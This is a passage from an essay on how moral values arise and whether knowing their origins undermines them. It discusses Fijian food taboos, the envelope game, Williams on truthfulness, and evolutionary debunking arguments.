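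The psychologist Donald Campbell gave his colleagues similar advice in 1975. He said they could not yet properly test their theories about matters such as child rearing, sex and guilt, and should therefore be careful about undermining traditional beliefs. But prosperous societies have kept slaves, so a society's success does not show that each of its rules contributed to that success, or that the rules were good for everyone who had to follow them.

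In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) looked for a rule with measurable effects in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where people eat a lot of reef fish. Some large fish carry ciguatera, a toxin that can make people ill for weeks and harm a fetus. Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning. Nearly all the women agreed that a pregnant woman must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, which are among the most poisonous animals the villagers eat. Hardly any had a taboo on staples such as yams and cassava.

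The researchers interviewed 75 women about 269 pregnancies and estimated how often they had got fish poisoning at different times in their lives.

| Period | Rate of poisoning per year | Compared with other times |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 7.0% | |
| All of pregnancy | 4.3% | 39% lower |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 4.8% | 31% lower |
| Breastfeeding | 2.7% | 61% lower |

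The last 28 weeks are a fairer test of the taboos than the whole pregnancy, because many women feel too sick to eat any fish in the first few months. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something else could have lowered the rates. They could not compare women who kept the taboos with women who ignored them, since almost everybody kept them. But breastfeeding women probably didn't just eat less, because they need more food than usual and reported craving fish.

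Fewer than 5% of the women said they had learned any taboos from experience. Most had learned them from their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and many also from elders or respected "wise women". They may still have known what the taboos were for, since a grandmother can explain that a fish is poisonous. But Joseph Henrich later wrote in *The Secret of Our Success* that the women agreed about what to avoid but not about why. Many said they did not know, and some said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* sums up the broad conclusion he draws from such cases as the view that faith, rather than reason, was instrumental to our ancestors' survival.

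Nobody could watch the taboos develop in Fiji, so in a 2019 experiment Maxime Derex and three colleagues studied in the laboratory how a technique improves. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. The students were arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student in the chain. After their attempts, the students answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster.

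The wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The students' average score on the questions testing their understanding of the wheels hardly changed, going from 4.6 to 4.5, which was only somewhat better than chance.

In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only 6 got one that covered both factors that mattered, the weights' distance from the centre and their balance. Students who received a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, because they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory. A partly correct explanation can therefore keep people from discovering the rest.

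The students had some understanding of the wheel. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin objects that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and notes that the students avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every way. They also knew they wanted speed and saw the result of every attempt. Nobody can measure the results of a moral rule that directly, so moral rules may improve much more slowly, or not at all.

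### From a useful practice to a value

None of the students had to care about the wheel for its own sake. A woman in Fiji could also avoid shark without valuing the taboo. She might only want a healthy baby, or fear what the neighbours would say. To value the taboo for its own sake, she has to see some reason to keep it that does not depend on such wants or fears.

Suppose someone offers her a piece of shark that a laboratory has shown to be safe, and nobody else will ever know. If she eats it happily, the taboo was only a means to her. If she refuses because she thinks a decent mother keeps the customs of her people, she probably values the taboo for its own sake. Its usefulness could explain why it spread, but something else has to explain how she came to value it that way. Two writers have recently proposed how the brain might produce such values.

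Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, begins with innate drives. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) distinguishes a part of the brain that learns, which includes the cortex, from an older part that contains drives specified by our genes. Genes can specify a reaction to a sweet taste, but each brain learns its own way of representing the thought "my friend is upset", so it is unclear how an innate circuit could recognise that thought.

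In *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2* (both 2025), Byrnes proposes that one circuit produces four kinds of reward. People enjoy it when a friend is happy (Sympathy Reward) and when a friend thinks well of them (Approval Reward). They also enjoy it when an enemy suffers (Schadenfreude Reward) and when they have upset an enemy (Provocation Reward). Approval Reward could turn a taboo into a value. If the woman imagines how her grandmother would see her, she may feel proud of refusing the shark even when she is alone.

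Byrnes compares Approval Reward with curiosity because people enjoy both even when a perfect planner would see no advantage in them. In some models, calculating the advantage would even destroy it.

His main evidence is how much of ordinary life the theory would explain, and nobody has yet found the circuit. Readers of the posts raised several objections. One said that gratitude feels more like a debt than like enjoying someone's good opinion, which fits Trivers's account better. The same reader cited a survey from Afghanistan in which 65% of people said they would save a surrendering enemy who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not. This is hard to reconcile with a simple pleasure in the suffering of enemies. Perhaps seeing someone in pain can briefly make people forget that he is an enemy, but allowing for that makes the theory harder to test.

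Another reader argued that Approval Reward could keep people enforcing a norm but could not have got them started. Sympathy for victims might explain why people first punished harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as dressing badly. Byrnes then suggested that social patterns first arise from non-social causes and have social effects later.

Beren Millidge, whose background is in neuroscience and machine learning, gives learning a larger role. On his account, children learn concepts such as fairness mainly from hearing people talk, and can predict what others will call fair before they care about fairness themselves. Praise and punishment then attach feelings to the concept. Feelings also spread between ideas that people often hear together. Someone who likes one of a political party's policies may come to like another, unrelated one, and would have trouble saying when or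 why.

Millidge also suggests how a new terminal value could arise. In the rule for cached values, experience changes estimates of reward but never the reward itself, so the rule doesn't explain how new terminal values form. Millidge points out that the brain regions that evaluate rewards receive signals from the cortex, which is why a photograph of a snake does not frighten us as a real snake would. Such signals might also make a learned concept rewarding. But the connections could exist without doing this, and Millidge expects many of his details to be wrong.

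Both accounts could be partly right. Byrnes's drives could supply the feelings, and Millidge's concepts could supply what the feelings are about. They differ in emphasis, since Millidge thinks that once people's basic needs are met, innate rewards become sparse and culture largely takes over. If Byrnes is right that approval matters so much, someone who has never cared what others think should find it hard to adopt their rules as values, even if he knows the rules well.

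A value may also be spread across several parts of the mind. *Ah Motiva 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) gives the example of friendship. Someone notices a friend in a crowd more readily than an acquaintance, has habits and skills that work best with the friend, and feels warmth when they meet. Each of these helps to restore the others. If the two friends drift apart, seeing each other in the street may be enough to revive the friendship. But if a person lost everything except the feeling of warmth, that feeling would probably fade, because nothing would draw the two back into their old ways of being together.

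If this is right, the friendship, like a town, has many parts, each with its own history. Someone could remember the first meeting perfectly and still know little about where the rest came from. Benson-Tilsen argues from examples rather than experiments, and does not think every value is like this. Valuing parliamentary government, for instance, affects many decisions but is made up of fewer parts of the mind.

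### Are these just stories?

It is easy to think of a use for almost anything. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues accepted stories about what traits are for merely because the stories were plausible. They compared these colleagues to Dr Pangloss, who says in Voltaire's *Candide* that noses exist to hold up spectacles. Denis likewise calls Smith "a true Panglossian".

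One good example of a food taboo can be misleading. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* contrasts Fiji with evidence that taboos elsewhere deprive pregnant women of nutritious food, which harms both mother and child. A taboo can also serve one part of a society at the expense of the people who obey it. *Food taboos* describes parts of Papua New Guinea where menstruating women may not eat fresh meat. People there say, for example, that future traps would fail if the women ate it, but the rule may also reserve the meat for others.

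Yet a taboo with a strange explanation may still be useful. According to *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link Between Subsistence Patterns*, Malagasy fishing communities associate eating moray eel with witchcraft, but avoiding it may protect mothers from real dangers. Women in Fiji also avoid moray eel, among other fish.

A functional explanation is more believable if it makes a prediction that could have turned out false. Henrich and Henrich tested such a prediction about a taboo that seems to have no use. Some women in Fiji also avoided freshwater eels, which are not poisonous. The researchers suspected that these women had heard less clearly which foods were forbidden and had generalised from moray eels. They therefore predicted that these women would also differ more from other women about other foods. The women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with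 the majority 87% of the time, compared with 93% for those who ate them. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' explanation of why fewer women avoid shark and turtle while breastfeeding, which they acknowledge they came up with after seeing the results.

Predictions from reciprocal altruism have sometimes failed. Chimpanzee food sharing fits a selfish model better, and so do many observations of people exchanging gifts. These cases show that two animals giving each other things need not be trading favours, but they do not refute Trivers's account of guilt or gratitude. Smith's claim that society would collapse without resentment is even harder to test, because nobody has found a society without it to compare with ours.

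These doubts do not affect Smith's point about the sleeping sentry, because people who feel resentment are not usually trying to preserve society, whether or not resentment has a function. But they matter to anyone who defends a sentiment by saying that it must be useful because it has lasted. To show that guilt is useful, for example, one would want to spend many years following people who feel little of it and see whether their friends and partners leave them more often.

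## Do some values work only when they are not held for their usefulness?

A woman in Fiji who learned that moray eel is poisonous could avoid eating it for that reason alone, and her baby would be just as safe as if she had kept the taboo against it out of respect for custom. Other values may benefit people only if people do not hold them for that benefit.

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve. He would release his victim if she promised not to give evidence against him, and she would gladly promise, but they both know she will have no reason to keep her word once she is free. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* uses the story to explain what the economist Robert Frank calls the commitment problem. The kidnapper could let her go if she valued keeping promises for its own sake and he could tell, but her promise is no use to either of them if she is honest only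 when it benefits her.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks which tastes would help people with problems of this kind. A blush can give away a lie, but people known to blush have an advantage wherever others need to trust them. In *Passions Within Reason* (1989), Frank extends the idea to emotions generally. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that guilt stops people from cheating when they could profit by it. Anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

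Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, object that Frank has to assume that nobody can evolve to imitate a committed person and then cheat when it is advantageous. A con artist who could blush at will, for example, would win the same trust and then betray it. *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that emotions can commit people in some situations, such as an "assurance game", where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

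### The envelope game

People think better of a colleague who agrees at once to read a draft than of one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain this with a game that needs a weaker assumption than Frank's. They assume only that people cannot secretly check how much they would give up by cooperating.

The game has two players, whom we can call the helper and the partner. Each round goes as follows:

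1. The helper receives a closed envelope. A note inside tells her whether the temptation to defect is low, which has probability *p*, or high.
2. She decides whether to open it.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. The partner, who has seen both decisions, ends the game or continues. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

The table shows the payoffs for one round, with numbers invented for illustration.

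| The helper's action | Helper's payoff | Partner's payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | *a* | *b* | 1 and 1 |
| Defects when the temptation is low | *cₗ* | *d* | 2 and −20 |
| Defects when the temptation is high | *cₕ* | *d* | 12 and −20 |

Defecting always gives the helper more in the current round and always harms the partner. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that low temptations are more common than high ones, and that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is less than 0. The second assumption means the partner would rather have no helper than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low. If *p* is 0.9, such a helper is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1 to the partner in the first round.

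Suppose that the helper always cooperates without looking, and that the partner will leave if she ever looks or defects. She can expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds, and so a total of *a*/(1 − *w*). If she looks, she will lose the partner after this round anyway, so she might as well defect too. On average, that earns her the low and high temptations weighted by how often they occur. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, which makes the arrangement an equilibrium, as long as

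$$\frac{a}{1-w} \ge p\,c_l + (1-p)\,c_h$$

A helper who looked every time and still cooperated would have to resist even the largest temptation. This strategy is an equilibrium only if *a*/(1 − *w*) is at least *cₕ*. Cooperation is easier to sustain without looking, because then only the average temptation matters.

| | Long relationship | Short relationship | Long relationship, smaller temptation |
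|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another round (*w*) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total from always cooperating | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Average temptation | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Highest temptation | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Equilibrium without looking? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equilibrium with looking? | No | No | Yes |

In the long relationship, cooperating without looking is worth 5 to the helper and her best alternative is worth 3, so she leaves the envelope closed. In the short one, cooperating is worth only 2, so she defects. When the highest temptation is 4, she would cooperate even if she looked, so her partner doesn't need to care whether she looks.

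The partner in the first column needs to care whether the helper looks. If he left only after a defection, the helper would do best to look every time and cooperate until the temptation was high. She would earn 7.5 on average, and he would lose about 3.9.

Even when the condition holds, people may not cooperate. If helpers always defect and partners always leave, nobody can do better by changing alone, so distrust is an equilibrium in every version of the game. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations of helpers and partners in which more successful strategies became more common. From many random starting mixes, the populations settled into one of three states. In one, helpers defected and partners left. In another, helpers cooperated without looking, and enough partners would have left if the helpers had looked. In the third, every helper cooperated, some looked, and partners objected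 only to defection. Each state was stable under the same conditions as the matching equilibrium, although the simulated players did not reason.

Hilbe and colleagues mention the criticism that this model relies on the helper always defecting once she has looked, whereas a real person who looked would probably still cooperate when the temptation was low. They avoid the problem with a one-round version. The partner sees whether the helper has looked, then decides whether to deal with her. If the partner agrees, the helper then cooperates or defects.

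In their main example, cooperation gives each player 4. Defecting gives the helper 1 if the temptation is low and 5 if it is high, and costs the partner 2 or 10. If the partner walks away, both get nothing. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 100 helpers and 100 partners who tended to imitate whoever was doing better:

- When the temptation was low 10% of the time, partners usually walked away. A helper who had not looked would have defected, because that paid 4.6 on average.
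- When it was low 40% of the time, helpers stopped looking and cooperated. Defecting without looking would have paid only 3.4, and dealing with a helper who looked would have cost a partner 4.4 on average.
- When it was low 80% of the time, partners put up with helpers who looked, and helpers cooperated about 80% of the time.

In this example, then, not looking matters only when high temptations are neither very rare nor very common.

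The envelope game does not solve the kidnapper's problem. The helper gains on average from a habit of cooperating, but the victim gains nothing by keeping her promise once she is free. She would need the stronger kind of commitment Frank describes.

A selfish helper could leave the envelope closed as a policy without valuing the partner, but she would open it if she were sure that nobody would find out. If she valued him for his own sake, she would have much less interest in what was inside. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that love and moral principles keep people from looking. They also think their model allows for authentic altruists, who help without expecting any reward and whom others trust more as a result.

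### Do people trust those who do not calculate?

Robert Trivers, who explained guilt and gratitude through the exchange of favours, wrote that someone who makes amends from a "calculating, self-serving motive" may cheat later, when circumstances favour it. Several experiments have tested whether people treat calculation as a warning sign.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan et al., 2016) reports two economic games that measured calculation by whether people chose to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them, or by how long they spent considering the cost. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more, and these cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

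Later results are less clear. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, measured trust by how much of their own money observers sent to someone. They confirmed that not checking the cost of helping was a sign of trustworthiness, but the evidence that observers trusted such helpers more was mixed. The pattern did not extend to people who paid to punish a cheat. FORRT's replication database also lists a failed 2024 attempt by Holzmeister and colleagues to replicate *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*.

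This is a problem for the envelope game, because not looking benefits a helper only if partners respond to it. If observers hardly notice whether someone checked what they would give up by helping, a helper might as well check.

Other evidence suggests that people care about motives. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had people choose between a generous and a mean way of dividing money. Only some knew from the start that their choice might matter in a later game of trust. A generous choice won more trust when the person had made it without knowing about the later game and the other player could be sure it was real than when it might have been strategic or a lie. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study in which people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet at once than of someone who hesitated.

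A value can earn trust for the people who hold it and still do little good for others, or even harm them. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people make sacrifices to contribute because this wins them trust later. The result is the same when the contributions benefit nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people who treat certain trade-offs as taboo, refusing even to consider them, gain a reputation for being trustworthy, while the resulting laws harm the rest of society. Their example is the ban on euthanasia, though the general point does not depend on their being right about it.

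### Williams on truthfulness

The philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought a man should save his drowning wife without consulting a principle, made a similar argument about honesty in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Queloz (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*.

Williams begins with an imaginary small society that has a language but no writing. Its members need to know about the dangers and opportunities around them, but nobody can be everywhere at once, so they have to pool what they know. The pool is useful only if people take care to get their beliefs right and report them honestly. Williams calls these dispositions Accuracy and Sincerity.

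Suppose a man in this society finds a tree full of ripe fruit. If he tells the others, they will eat most of it. If he values honesty only for what it brings him, he will say he found nothing and keep using what the others report. If many people do the same, nobody can rely on what anyone says. Honesty mostly benefits other people, so the practice can survive only if most people think honesty is worth having for its own sake.

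Williams does not claim that any society began like this. The story is a model, meant to bring out what truthfulness does for people. He concludes that something is an intrinsic good, meaning here something to value for its own sake, if it meets two conditions:

1. People need, or very nearly need, to treat it as an intrinsic good in order to meet basic human needs.
2. They can coherently treat it as one.

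The second condition requires people to be able to make sense of honesty "from the inside", by relating it to their emotions and to other things they value. Seeing that it would be useful to value honesty is not enough. The ancient Greeks connected honesty with honour and shame, and later societies connected it with self-respect and freedom from manipulation.

Meeting both conditions is enough to make something an intrinsic good, but neither is necessary, so something could be an intrinsic good even if nobody needed to treat it as one. A miser who connects his love of coins with his feelings about security and independence may meet the second condition. He does not meet the first, because human life does not depend on people loving money for itself.

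Colin McGinn objected in a review that showing what a virtue is for can give it only instrumental value. Williams admitted that his story shows only that people need to treat truthfulness as though it had intrinsic value, but he denied that this makes its value a pretence. He held that something is an intrinsic good if people need to value it for its own sake and can make sense of doing so.

Someone who thinks values exist independently of human attitudes could object that Williams has explained why people believe honesty is good in itself but has left open whether it is. This disagreement is about what makes a value correct, and it does not affect whether people can hold that value.

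### Self-effacing functionality

Queloz calls a practice self-effacingly functional if it is useful only because people do not engage in it for its usefulness. Such a practice must meet four conditions, which truthfulness seems to meet:

- **Functionality:** the practice makes a useful difference to the lives of those who engage in it. Honest people can share what they know.
- **Autonomy:** people have motives for it that do not depend on its being useful in the case at hand. An honest man reports the fruit tree even when silence would serve him better.
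- **Dependence:** the practice can be useful only if it meets the autonomy condition. If people were honest only when it was useful, free riders would ruin the practice.
- **Explanatory connection:** the practice meets the autonomy condition because of this dependence. People came to value honesty for its own sake because honesty would not have worked otherwise.

Eating sweet fruit meets only the first two conditions. People eat it because they like it, and it is good for them, but they could keep eating it for their health if they stopped liking it. The Fijian taboos fail the dependence condition in the same way. If a woman does not know what a taboo is for, that is an accident of how she learned it.

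Thomas Nagel thought many ethical norms, including promise-keeping, property rights and the rule of law, work like truthfulness. The example of the kidnapper's victim shows why promise-keeping might work this way. Resentment plausibly does too. Adam Smith thought it protects society, and it would deter fewer offenders if people felt it only when punishment was worth the trouble.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. Even if a society needs people to value honesty for its own sake, that need does not explain how people come to value it that way. Perhaps communities of opportunists fell apart, or parents who depended on their children's reports scolded them for lying. Williams's model makes such explanations plausible, but we would need evidence about real societies to know whether any of them is true.

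### Is this utilitarianism in disguise?

McGinn also complained that Williams's argument looked like "a thinly disguised form of utilitarianism". Utilitarians hold that only well-being is good in itself. Indirect utilitarians add that people often produce more well-being by valuing other things, such as honesty, for their own sake. The resemblance would be embarrassing, because Williams had spent years criticising utilitarianism.

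Williams objected that indirect utilitarianism stops working when people think about it. An indirect utilitarian is supposed to believe that honesty is valuable for its own sake, and also that it is valuable only for its effects. These beliefs cannot both be true. Indirect utilitarians usually answer that people can hold the first in daily life and the second in what Joseph Butler called a "cool hour" of reflection. Williams did not think anyone could keep the two apart.

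Queloz defends Williams by pointing out that Williams did not believe that only well-being has intrinsic value. Williams could therefore hold that honesty is both valuable for its own sake and useful. More exactly, people value honesty for its own sake, and it is useful that they do. The first claim is about honesty and the second is about people's valuing it, so they do not conflict.

The two views also justify honesty differently. Suppose Maria could make her brother a little happier by telling him a lie that nobody would ever discover. If she is an indirect utilitarian, she may believe that it is best to be the sort of person who does not tell such lies. But on reflection, she has to admit that this lie would do more good than the truth. On Williams's view, the deception itself counts against the lie. The usefulness of honesty mainly explains why people care about it, so she still has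 a reason to be honest when honesty is not useful.

This seems a good answer to the charge of instability, but it depends on Williams's claim that honesty really is an intrinsic good, so a utilitarian who rejects that claim will not be persuaded. Queloz also concedes that the argument gives people only a provisional reason to keep valuing honesty for its own sake. If a society reliably paid people to tell the truth, the payments might serve the same purpose.

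The argument also gives a liar no reason to reform. He can agree that communication would break down if everyone lied, yet keep lying because most people don't. In Queloz's view, the argument is meant for people who already value truthfulness, and gives them more confidence in that value.

### Smyth's elves

Queloz calls Williams's method "pragmatic genealogy". In *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), he compares it to the work of an archaeologist who digs up a mysterious object and tries to figure out its purpose by imagining the lives of the people who used it. A pragmatic genealogist imagines people without a certain idea, shows what need would lead them to adopt it, and infers that the idea meets the same need for us.

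Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, argues that this inference is unreliable, partly because our circumstances may differ from those in the story. People in an imaginary society might begin to hunt because they would otherwise starve. We need food too, but it does not follow that hunting keeps modern societies fed. The people in these stories also usually live in small groups and deal with each other face to face, so the stories are a poor guide to societies of millions.

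Smyth also tells an absurd genealogy of his own. Two hundred elves, whose skin comes in five colours, take turns at every job and never get good at any of them. They decide to specialise by colour, so that the green elves hunt and fish, the brown elves heal, and so on, and they prosper. Real people also differ in skin colour and need a division of labour, so by the same reasoning we should conclude that racial concepts exist to organise our work, and be grateful for them. But historical research supports a very different account. The philosopher Charles Mills argued that Europeans came to believe in inferior races because the belief rationalised slavery and colonial rule.

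One could correct an imaginary story by adding historical detail until it matched the real world. Smyth replies that we might as well study the history from the start.

Smyth's elf story is a weaker objection to Williams's case than to the method in general. The elves needed to divide their labour, but they could have drawn lots instead of sorting each other by colour. Williams claims that people need, or nearly need, to value truthfulness for its own sake, and Smyth's story contains nothing comparable. Truthfulness is also too old for anyone to trace its beginnings, since any group that talked must have relied on it to some degree. Smyth accepts that the method might help with practices whose history we know little about, though he suspects there are few of them.

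His point about scale is more troubling for Williams. Modern societies have contracts, courts and professional reputations, which give people selfish reasons to be honest with strangers. These may make it less necessary than in a small group for people to value honesty for its own sake. They probably don't make it unnecessary, because courts depend on honest witnesses, and nobody can check most of what other people tell them. Finding out how necessary it still is would require studying real societies rather than a model of a small one.

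Smyth uses the history of race to show that ordinary historical research can also discover self-effacing functions. Many people in the slave trade sincerely believed that Africans were inferior, and the belief would not have served its purpose if they had held it because it was profitable. If he is right, the belief seems to meet Queloz's conditions, at least for those who profited. It does not meet Williams's first condition, because no basic human need depends on it. A self-effacing value can therefore be vile, so anyone defending one has to ask whom it serves and whom it harms.

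### Knowing the function without acting on it

None of these accounts requires people to be ignorant of what their values are for. In the envelope game, the helper must not look inside the envelope, but she can understand the rules. When Hilbe and colleagues analyse their version, they assume that she reasons backwards from the last move, so she knows why she does better by not looking. Their simulated players come to behave the same way by imitation, without this understanding. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that most evolutionary models of cooperation are neutral at best about whether the players understand the game.

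Queloz's autonomy condition likewise restricts people's motives, not their knowledge. An honest person may know a great deal about what honesty does for society, or may never have thought about it. But she cannot make her honesty depend on its being useful each time, because she would sooner or later find a case in which honesty was not useful. Queloz denies that learning the function of truthfulness must weaken anyone's attachment to it. Whether learning about a value's origin can discredit it in other cases is a separate question.

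Williams does require people to understand something about their values. They have to be able to connect honesty with other things they care about, and so have some idea of what is good about it. A woman who says that lying to her friends would be a way of using them meets this requirement, even if she doesn't know how she came to feel that way or why societies need people like her.

People with such values need not know what the values are for, so their inability to explain the usefulness doesn't mean something is wrong. It is also little evidence that they are sincere, because a con artist can claim that he just believes in honesty.

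A colleague who has read about the envelope game knows that agreeing at once to read a draft will make people trust her. If she agrees for that reason, she has a reason to find out first whether the author will ever be able to return the favour. If she agrees because the author is a friend who needs help, she can know about the game and still agree without asking how long the draft is.

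## Does learning where a value came from undermine it?

Knowing what honesty does for society need not make anyone less honest, but other discoveries about where a value came from can make it harder to keep. Suppose a man has always felt that it is shameful to leave one's home town, but has no idea where the feeling came from. He might learn that the local mill paid the school to teach children this so that workers would not move away for better wages. Or he might learn that his great-grandparents came to feel this way after seeing how old people fared when all their children had gone. The first discovery seems to count against the value and the second in its favour, but until he makes one of them, he doesn't know which way the value's origin counts.

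Ignorance alone gives him some reason to be less confident, and an illustration with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose that his view is either right or wrong, that views with a reliable origin are right 90% of the time, and that views with an unreliable origin are right 50% of the time, like a coin toss. If a share *s* of views like his have reliable origins, his confidence should be

$$P(\text{right}) = 0.9s + 0.5(1 - s)$$

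The last column of the table adds a separate reason for the view. He would be four times as likely to come across this reason if the view were right as he would if it were wrong.

| What he knows about the origin | Confidence | Confidence with a separate reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is reliable | 90% | 97% |
| Unknown, but 80% of such origins are reliable | 82% | 95% |
| Unknown, but 50% are reliable | 70% | 90% |
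| Unknown, but 20% are reliable | 58% | 85% |
| It is unreliable | 50% | 80% |

If he had always assumed the origin was reliable, admitting that he doesn't know should lower his confidence by 8 percentage points in the second row and 32 in the fourth. Learning about the mill lowers it to 50%, which is a reason to stop being sure but not to believe the opposite. The separate reason helps a great deal, provided it doesn't also come from the mill. If he worries about lonely old people only because the mill's schoolbooks were full of them, he cannot count that worry as further support.

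The arithmetic is easier than finding the numbers for it, because no one can measure how often an origin leads people to correct values without already knowing which values are correct.

### The genetic fallacy

A mathematician may think of a theorem in a dream and then prove it. Rejecting the proof because of the dream would commit the genetic fallacy, which confuses how a view arose with whether it is justified. Queloz (2018) argues in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons* that the mistake lies in relying on irrelevant facts about origins, and that some facts about origins are relevant.

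A value's origins are relevant when a practice bases its authority on its history. A democratic decision binds people partly because they voted for it, so evidence of vote rigging undermines its authority. Catholic bishops claim an authority passed down in an unbroken line from the Apostles, and a historian could in principle support or refute that claim. If a man from a mill town defends his feeling by saying that his people have always felt this way, evidence that the feeling is no older than the mill weakens his defense.

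Most terminal values do not depend on a belief about their origin. A woman who loves the sea does not usually think it is worth loving because of how she came to love it. Learning the origin of a value like hers can still be relevant, because it can show how likely that origin was to lead to a correct value.

### The debunking argument

A debunking argument combines a causal premise about what produced a belief or value with an epistemic premise that this cause does not track the truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia. But you lose your justification for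 the belief and would need to look the matter up. This inference does not commit the genetic fallacy, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, sets out the evolutionary version of the argument roughly as follows:

1. Evolution influenced our moral beliefs.
2. Evolution favours whatever increases fitness, not moral truth.
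3. The true moral beliefs and the adaptive ones come apart.
4. So a process that is a bad guide to moral truth influenced our moral beliefs.
5. A belief that such a process has influenced is likely to be mistaken.
6. So our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

The third step is easy to overlook. Evolution did not shape our eyes for the sake of truth either, but they are fairly reliable because seeing dangers such as cliffs helped people survive. Few people think morality matches fitness as closely as accurate sight does. For example, having as many babies as possible may increase fitness, but nobody has a duty to do it.

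The argument is about beliefs, but a terminal value may also involve desires and emotions. The argument can undermine a value by casting doubt on the belief that usually comes with it, that the thing is worth valuing.

### Street's dilemma

The best-known version of the argument is aimed at realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) begins with the causal premise. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, to help their own children before strangers and to return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have run off cliffs and attacked their young, so they would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that some of these behaviours are called for.

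Street claims that natural selection shaped simple tendencies to feel that a situation demands a certain response, rather than finished moral judgements. People later built their judgements on these tendencies, and sometimes rejected them. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's infants, and women might not hold it against them.

A realist then has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to the independent truths about value. If they are unrelated, our values could match those truths only by luck. The realist may answer that people can correct their values through reflection. Street replies that we can assess a value only by relying on other values, so if selection distorted them all, we would be checking distorted values against each other. In the mill town, this would be like testing one lesson from the mill's schoolbooks against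 another.

The realist can instead say that selection favoured people who could recognise truths about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, that certain values helped our ancestors because they led to useful behaviour. The feeling that one should return a favour links a situation to a response, just as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. This explains why the feeling spread, whether or not anyone ought to return favours. The realist's hypothesis adds independent truths that explain nothing further, and it leaves unclear why recognising them would help anybody survive.

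Street concludes that realism about value is false and that what is valuable depends on what we value. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. On her view, people can still be mistaken about what is valuable, because they might reject one of their values if they examined it in light of the others. Someone who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse is wrong if he would give up this view after thinking everything through.

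The causal premise is open to doubt. Street calls the evolutionary claims speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical objections to both Street's hypothesis and Joyce's. Weak biology may weaken the dilemma less than expected, because Street points out that any sufficiently large influence on our values, including culture, would raise the same problem. But anyone who substitutes culture for evolution has to show that moral truth plays no part in the best explanation of cultural change, which is harder to show when the change came about through long public argument.

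### Joyce, Singer and Greene

Joyce argues that humans have an innate capacity for moral judgement that evolved because it helped them cooperate. If so, we can explain why people have moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true. Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs have lost their justification, whereas Street uses the threat of scepticism as a reason to reject realism.

Other debunking arguments target only particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, which natural selection is unlikely to favour. Singer also applies the idea to culture. *The independence of medical ethics* quotes his claim that many of our moral intuitions were "shaped by our parents and our teachers", who were religious or had learned from people who were. Isaac Wiegman has tried to debunk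 the belief in retribution. If his argument succeeds, it would also count against the resentment that Adam Smith admired.

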